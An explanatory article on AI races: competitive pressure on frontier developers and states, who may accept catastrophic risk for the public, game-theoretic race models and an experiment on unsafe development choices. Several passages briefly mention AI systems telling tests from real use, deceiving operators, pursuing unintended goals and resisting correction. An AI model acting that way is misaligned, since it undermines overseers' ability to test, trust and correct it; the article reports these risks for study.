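# AI races and who may accept their risks on behalf of others

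## What an AI race is, and what it means to accept a risk for others

An AI race is a competition to be first to build, release or control more capable artificial intelligence. Companies compete with each other and, on many accounts, the United States competes with China. Coming second may mean that a company loses its customers or a state loses its security. This fear of losing pushes each competitor to move faster, or take less care, than it would without rivals, and the pressure is called race dynamics.

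Many researchers, and some of the companies building advanced AI, think it could do harm on a scale that nobody could repair. Most of the people who would be harmed have no say in how fast AI is built. This leads to two disputes, one about whether competition makes developers and states accept more danger, and the other about whether anyone may accept that danger for everybody else.

### Who is competing, and for what

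The companies leading the race are called frontier developers, and they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and DeepSeek is one of several Chinese rivals. American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, according to a count in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts.

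Revenue is the plainest prize. Anthropic's sales in May 2026 came to $47 billion at a yearly rate, according to Fortune (2026), while investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. In October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a close reading of the parts that he thought mattered. By his account in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power. A company with promises of that size needs its sales to keep growing, which makes any pause expensive. Mowshowitz also reads the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Developers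 compete for researchers too: the technology columnist M.G. Siegler puts talent on his list of what the race is for in Siegler (2026), *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

States compete for strategic advantage. Some analysts believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) could dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build it first. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are racing yet. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note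 that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips. They worry that talk of a race may create one, since China may feel compelled to compete if it believes, even mistakenly, that the United States is already doing so.

### How speed can cost safety

Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. This tempts developers to test less at a time when good testing has become harder. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. A hurried developer can also release a model before its safeguards are ready, such as the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests or the monitoring that catches misuse. Less visibly, the developer can move people and computing power from safety research to making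 models more capable. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and to make it much harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. They also expect it to increase secrecy, which would hamper public debate about the dangers.

Governments may likewise hesitate to require precautions that slow their own industry if they think other countries are not requiring them. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

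*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as rapid development in pursuit of strategic or economic advantage that increases the risk of unsafe releases. The definition includes the harm, but whether competition has this effect, and how strongly, is an empirical question. Developers can also have reasons to resist competitive pressure. One participant thought that they would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because the public and regulators would turn against the whole industry. A company that expects an accident to hurt its business has a commercial reason to take care.

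Developers sometimes accept delay. Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, and warned investors that such measures may slow it relative to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In late November 2026, amid wider proposals to slow the field down, the company postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

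### What could go wrong

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. People could use AI to develop biological weapons, or to cripple power grids and banks with cyberattacks. AI systems could pursue goals that their makers never intended and resist correction. Whoever controls the best systems could gain power that nobody can later take away. Even without any single disaster, societies could hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer steer their own future. Rivalry between nuclear-armed states could end in war if AI shortened the time for decisions in a crisis or led one side to believe that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

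Some writers use the word more narrowly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer control where civilisation is going. They do so because they think each outcome needs its own argument. For example, evidence that an AI system can deceive its operators supports one step towards a catastrophe but doesn't prove that the later steps would follow.

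### Taking, imposing and accepting a risk

A climber who goes up a loose rock face alone risks her own life for a summit she wants. A driver who speeds through a village endangers the people on the pavement. This is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. A parent who agrees to an operation on a small child also exposes someone else to danger, but does so as the child's representative, and the hospital may act on the parent's consent.

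Risk acceptance is the decision that a known risk is low enough, or worth enough, to go ahead. The driver may have made such a decision as carefully as the parent did. What the parent has and the driver lacks is standing, which means being the right party to make a decision for others. (Courts have a rule of the same name about who may sue. That rule, legal standing, is a separate matter.)

A frontier developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on the public, but it is much less clear whether the developer can also accept that risk on the public's behalf. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often leave implicit in their policies how much danger they will tolerate, and that no established mechanism exists for checking that decision before a model's release. Some developers count only marginal risk, the danger that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies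 already pose. In a race, this measure can allow a lot of added risk, because each competitor's latest release raises the baseline for the next one.

Anthropic's structure shows that a company can be required to consider people's interests without giving them a say in its decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the votes are divided among the founders, the shareholders, the employees and a trust that can elect a majority of the board. Being at risk of harm from the company's models does not entitle a person to a vote.

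Part of the difficulty is economic, because an AI race creates externalities, which are costs or risks that fall on people other than the one who decides to create them. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm (probability times cost) is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But the developer cannot lose more than it has. If the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so the release looks profitable. Insurance could narrow this gap by charging the developer in advance for the danger to others. However, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

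A developer with no rivals would face the same calculation, but rivalry makes waiting more expensive. Without rivals, the developer could spend three months on further tests and earn its billion three months late, but with a competitor close behind, it might not earn the billion at all. It can also tell itself that the competitor would release an equally dangerous model anyway, so holding back would spare nobody.

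Consent, meaning agreement by the person exposed, is the usual way to make it acceptable to endanger someone else. It comes in forms of very different strength:

- Actual consent is agreement that a person gives, as when a patient signs a form after hearing the dangers of an operation.
- Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct, as when a passenger stays aboard after the captain has warned of rough seas.
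- Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give if someone asked.

### Four questions

People arguing about AI races tend to conflate four questions: whether the risk is real, whether racing increases it, whether it is worth taking, and who is entitled to decide.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Someone may believe that AI could destroy humanity and still think that racing makes little difference, because a single unhurried developer would fail at the same technical problem. Someone else may grant that racing adds to the danger but want to race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that Washington might not use the lead that way, that China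 might attack before losing the contest, and that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether the risk is worth taking. Even if he is right, it takes a further argument to show that one government, or the heads of a few companies, may accept that risk for everyone else.

A decision can be good even if the person who made it lacked the standing to make it. Suppose a surgeon is performing a routine knee operation on a patient under anaesthetic. He notices a small hernia, judges correctly that it will cause trouble in a few years, and repairs it. The repair carried little risk, was done well, and left the patient better off. She accepts the result and his assessment of the risk, but objects that the choice was hers, that she would have been awake to make it by the evening, and that nobody asked her. The surgeon may answer that she would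 have said yes. Even if he is right, this appeal to hypothetical consent does not explain why he was free to skip a question he could easily have asked.

Few people would blame the surgeon if the patient had been bleeding to death and there had been no time to wake her. Having the standing to make a choice also doesn't make the choice wise. If the patient were fully informed and refused a repair she badly needed, she would be making a mistake, but she would still have the right to refuse.

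The philosopher David Estlund calls the surgeon's error the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better by itself gives someone the right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this point to proposals to let a superintelligent AI govern people, but it applies equally to the humans who build one. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei may be better informed than almost anyone who hears him, which affects how far to trust his estimate but does not settle whether he may act on it for the rest of humanity.

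Surgery differs from AI development in that the surgeon had only one patient to ask, and she would receive all the benefit. An AI developer cannot get an answer from all eight billion people, and some of those who would live with the result are not yet born. If every living person had a veto, nobody could run an airline or build a dam. A lack of individual consent therefore cannot be enough to condemn a risk, and philosophers disagree about what must take its place. One candidate that Rost describes is fiduciary authority. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, need not be chosen by the people concerned, but must act in their interest under an arrangement that can be revoked. That last condition is hard to meet when the fiduciary's decision might be irreversible.

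### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether the risk is real is mainly a question for technical research: tests of AI systems, records of incidents, and arguments about what more capable systems would do. Studies of competition cannot answer it, and how much their findings matter depends on how seriously one takes the danger.

Formal models can show that racing raises the risk under stated assumptions and identify which assumption is responsible, but they cannot show that real developers fit those assumptions. Experiments provide somewhat closer evidence because they observe people's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether people in a simplified race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own appetite for risk or their place in the race, and its title indicates that their place matters most. Players in a game,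 however, are in a very different position from executives and ministers. Company records cover real decisions, but nobody can rerun those decisions without the rivals to see whether they would have changed. Histories of earlier state decisions, such as those about the atomic bomb, have the same limitation. They do show who made the decisions in practice, but not who was entitled to make them.

Surveys and citizens' panels help show whether the risk is worth taking, because they record how much danger people say they would accept and in return for what. But a majority that accepts a risk in a poll has not consented for the minority, or given binding consent for itself. Philosophical argument is the main source on who is entitled to decide. It also helps with weighing a small chance of an enormous loss, though the probabilities have to come from elsewhere. Law determines what a developer may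 do without asking and who can hold it responsible for the consequences. Where no law applies, a company is free to proceed, but it may still be in the surgeon's position.

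## Formal models of racing and safety

A formal model of a race specifies the choices open to each competitor and assigns a number to how much each competitor values each outcome. Researchers then work out what each competitor would do if it pursued those values consistently. The answer is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

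### The basic model

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, and loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6.

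Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They thought the first case, where a team does not know even its own capability, was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was.

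### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose that two teams know everything about each other, and that the leader is ahead in capability by D (the paper writes Δ). The leader chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by making up the gap with thinner precautions, which means a safety level just below s − D. If it does this it wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of about s − D, so undercutting is worth s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

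s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, where D is its lead, or full safety if D is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.05, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05 to it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. Conceding would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the laggard would cut its safety to win. Halving the enmity to 0.4 lets the leader double its safety to 0.5. The laggard could still win with a safety level of almost 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because conceding is now worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

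With no rival, the leader in this example would choose full safety because it would gain nothing by taking less care, so all of the danger comes from competition. That result depends partly on the model's assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by taking enough care. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that an unhurried developer would fail too.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

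Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives an overall chance of disaster. For μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these figures:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

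Enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually raises it too. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1-in-n chance of winning, and a team's low safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each team therefore has less reason to take precautions as n grows. The equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and μ is the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting. A higher μ makes every version of the race safer.

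More surprisingly, information does harm, because it lets teams adjust their precautions to their position in the race. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can make the race safer. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

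The race is bad for the teams as well. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 and full information, that payoff is 0.29. If both teams could bind themselves to full safety, it would be 0.5.

### Races between states

In the basic model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep the basic model's payoffs but let the weaker of two states win sometimes. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In an extremely decisive race, the leader's safety is again D/e. As luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a state win, and the states generally take more care.

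Luck also changes the result about information. When two states learn each other's strength, they may relax if they are far apart or race harder if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

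In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance through its own failed tests. Both states then take less care, because a state's precautions slow it down as much as before but remove a smaller part of the total danger.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose understanding of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can hold back, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky version, so a close race is more dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. In the basic model, by contrast, a narrower lead always means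 less safety.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state will deploy a powerful system if the chance of disaster is 15% but not if it is 20%, and otherwise uses a weaker system with a 5% chance. Research that lowers the powerful system's risk from 20% to 15% then leads the state to deploy it, which triples the state's risk. The state ends up safer than it was with the weaker system only if further research brings the powerful system's risk below 5%.

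### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion from the basic model. In Polborn's model, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Since the least restrained player determines whether this happens, a more cautious player gives up strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose equally loose restraints, and the player who most wants to win sets the level.

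Suppose winning is a tenth as good for a player as a catastrophe is bad. In one of Polborn's worked examples, where strength has a moderate effect on who wins, his formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If the strongest player is much more likely to win, the chances are 42%, 32% and 21%. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibria, and there is always another in which everyone is totally reckless. The risk is highest with two players because either can change who wins with a little extra effort. With many players, the same effort seldom changes who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it.

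*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes into speed, which makes crowding dangerous. This cannot happen in the 2025 model, because restraint there uses up no resources.

The firms' model also has a critical number of competitors, above which firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than that number. According to an account of the work from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), extra resources can improve safety where there are few firms, and one firm's credible commitment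 to go slower should lead its rivals to slow down as well.

These models have different implications for whether a regulator should let two AI companies merge, depending on whether developers are short of resources for safety work or could be safer simply by restraining what they have already built.

### Developers who copy what works

Executives may imitate whoever is doing well instead of working out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by copying. In the model, some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. Unsafe developers move faster, but each runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

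When the prize is close and large, two thresholds matter. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one (the paper calls this ratio s). Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they earn it v times as fast and lose it with probability p. Safety is therefore better for the pair as a group if 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v.

For safety to spread by copying, it has to do better against a mixture of opponents. Against an equal mixture, a safe developer gets half the prize from safe rivals and almost nothing from unsafe ones. An unsafe developer gets all of it from safe rivals and half from unsafe ones, again multiplied by v(1 − p). This requires p > 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

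- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and it is where they think regulation would help. It grows when more than two developers race at once.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

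If the prize is far off, ordinary earnings along the way matter more. Safe developers then tend to do well, particularly if customers find out about unsafe products and refuse them. When the risk is low, developers can even be too cautious and would earn more by taking chances.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested a similar game on human players, adds a strategy in which developers start unsafe and then copy their rival. When successful strategies spread quickly through the simulated population, developers who are always unsafe dominate if the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, those who start unsafe and then copy dominate at 60%, and those who start safe and then copy dominate at 90%.

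The advice to leave low-risk races alone depends on who suffers the setback. In the main model of Han and his co-authors, the unsafe developer suffers it. When the prize is close, they get the same thresholds if the racers share the damage, but they still define "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A 30% chance that a company ruins itself may be acceptable for the sake of faster progress, but that doesn't make a 30% chance that it ruins a city acceptable.

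### Slowing down alone

Whether one side should slow down by itself depends on how it ranks four outcomes. Three standard games cover the main possibilities. In this table 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 its worst:

| Game | Both slow down | It slows, rival races | It races, rival slows | Both race | Effect of slowing down alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | The rival races anyway |
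| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Worthwhile if the rival is likely to follow |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Avoids the worst outcome but lets the rival win |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only an enforceable agreement can stop the race. In a stag hunt, each side would gladly slow down if it were sure the other would too, so both mainly need reassurance and ways to check what the other is doing. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each does better to swerve if the other won't, which gives both a reason to look as stubborn as possible.

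*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how AI models choose in strategic games. It treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out catastrophe, which makes racing look better than it otherwise would. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a future one.

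*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, puts the risk of catastrophe back into the model. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, doom is worth −9, and nothing changes if neither side builds. If the chance of doom is 5%, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 20%, building alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. The change happens at 10%. Amodei's estimate is at least that high, and the post notes that Elon Musk's is too. But the 10% threshold assumes that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a leader who expected victory to bring vast power or a much longer life might have a far higher threshold.

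Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes a similar argument in an essay on restraining AI development. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. To illustrate with invented values, the country might rate a world it leads at 100, a world its competitor leads at 40, a mixed world at 70 and extinction at 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 and rushing alone 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the country would rather go slowly if its competitor does too. If it instead rates a world led by its competitor at 0 and a mixed world at 50, mutual restraint is worth only 45, and the country would rather rush alone even though the chances of extinction are the same.

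Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety, which works for as long as the head start lasts. Or it can drop out and fall behind, but the danger from everyone still racing remains. A developer that drops out could still do safety research that others can use, or ease the pressure on them a little.

The size of the lead can also decide which game is being played. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition.) They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and that a state that pauses is completely safe and may still win. C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. Their formulas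 give these results for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where capability counts for a lot:

- Both race if C is below about 1.6.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

With more uncertainty about who would win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Suppose that C is 3 and one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale. The leader pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses. If neither state had a lead, the same fear of catastrophe would have let them trust each other to stop. Roussel and colleagues think governments' perception of C is rising, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety summits that began in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks losing control of AI would be several times as bad as winning is good.

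### People who are not in the race

In the models so far, only the competitors have payoffs. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe the chance of disaster as the risk to "a neutral third party", but that party, whose position most people share, has no payoff and makes no choices.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each person's current life is worth 100 to them and that a catastrophe would take all of it from everyone, including the developer's own people. If there is no catastrophe, the founders, staff and shareholders of the firm that deploys first each gain 20 in wealth and influence, while everyone else gains 1 from better medicine and cheaper goods.

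| Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for an insider of the first firm | Expected result for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +19.4 | +0.5 |
| 5% | +14.0 | −4.1 |
| 30% | −16.0 | −29.3 |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, an insider expects to gain 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14. If the firm has 10,000 insiders, together they expect to gain 140,000, while the other eight billion people expect to lose about 32 billion. Insiders face the same chance of dying as everyone else, but they have more to gain if the catastrophe doesn't happen. An insider would therefore accept a chance of catastrophe of up to about 17%, while anyone else would accept only about 1%.

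The result depends on how much good the technology would do. If everyone else gained more than 5.3 each, the 5% gamble would be in their interest too. People who expect AI to cure most diseases could reasonably think the gamble is in everyone's interest.

Competition can lead a firm's insiders to deploy a dangerous system even when they would be better off if nobody deployed one. The last column of the table also applies to the insiders of a firm that loses. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and that if one firm waits, a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. Going first is worth −16 to the firm's insiders and waiting is worth −29.3, so they go first. Their expected loss from catastrophe is 30 either way, so only the prize affects their choice. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds that the risk of catastrophe cancels out in the same way in a model of the race between the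 United States and China, until the racers face some loss from failure that is theirs alone. This cancellation also explains why the firms above the critical number in the Bueno de Mesquita model keep going.

The cancellation is exact only if the two systems are equally dangerous and only one is deployed. If both firms deployed, and each system carried an independent 30% risk, the total risk would be 51%, so joining the race would increase the risk. A firm whose system is safer than its rival's lowers everyone's risk by deploying first. However, if every firm in a race believes its own system is safer than its rivals', at least one of them must be wrong.

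### Whether real competitors have these payoffs

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing, or a developer's lead on the same scale as its precautions. RAND, an American policy research organisation, presents its own model of the race as a "mathematically neutral" way to compare strategies. Comparing strategies is a sensible use for a model, since two people who disagree about racing can use it to find which number they disagree about.

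Observing competitors' behavior would not settle the matter either. A developer that warns about catastrophe, asks for regulation and keeps building may be caught in a race it would like to slow. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the developer may instead think its own AI will be safer than anyone else's, or privately consider the danger small.

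A government or company may not have a single set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as one rational actor, although a governing party facing an election may want things that are bad for the country in the long run. Carlsmith adds that competitors may have false beliefs. A competitor that does not think AI could escape control will race whatever the others do, and will see no benefit in an agreement for everyone to slow down.

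## Experiments on racing and on taking risks for other people

Experimenters can avoid the problem of unknown payoffs by setting the payoffs themselves. They invite people to play a simplified race for money and record what the players choose.

### A race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a race of this kind online in 2024 and 2025, and describe it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings and progress.

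Whoever had gone further by the end of the race won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, and Unsafe paid more than Safe. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. Losers faced no setback, even if they had chosen Unsafe.

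The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For a race of nine rounds, the average length that the rules imply, a player's expected points work out as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
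| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

Two players who both race lose nothing by it when the maximum risk is 10%, but they lose almost everything when it is 90%. Even at 90%, a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who stays Safe while the rival always races gets about 5 points in every version. Players therefore have an incentive to edge ahead at all three levels of risk.

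Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how the player raced. Neither hypothesis held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who had picked bolder gambles did not race more dangerously.

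Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after Domingos and Han allowed for the players' backgrounds and risk preferences. The higher rate may be due partly to who was playing, since South Africans made up 69% of the players in this version, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

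### Rivals and falling behind

When their hypotheses failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices that 338 participants in 172 pairs made after the first round. The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

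The finding in the title, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were none, was 0.048 in one version of the analysis, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, and 0.113 in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely, if anything.

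These results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers found them by searching the data. A search through many possible patterns will usually turn up a few by luck, so a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence here. The evidence for the finding about rivals is stronger, since its p-value was about 0.002 and its direction was the same in every analysis. But it also weakened in the analysis that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057. Part of the apparent reaction to rivals may be due to some pairs playing more dangerously than others throughout.

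Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments that make the findings more plausible. People in those experiments took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize, though the size of the effect depended on the details of the contest. A new experiment could preregister the two patterns and test them directly, for example by having a computer play the rival and choose Safe or Unsafe at random.

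The experiment can suggest how people behave once they are in a race, but it cannot show that competition makes them less careful, because every participant had a rival. Showing that would require a comparison with people who develop the technology alone.

### Language models in the same race

Some researchers use language models as simulated participants in experiments, which is much cheaper than paying people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself, and compared the models' choices with those of the human players.

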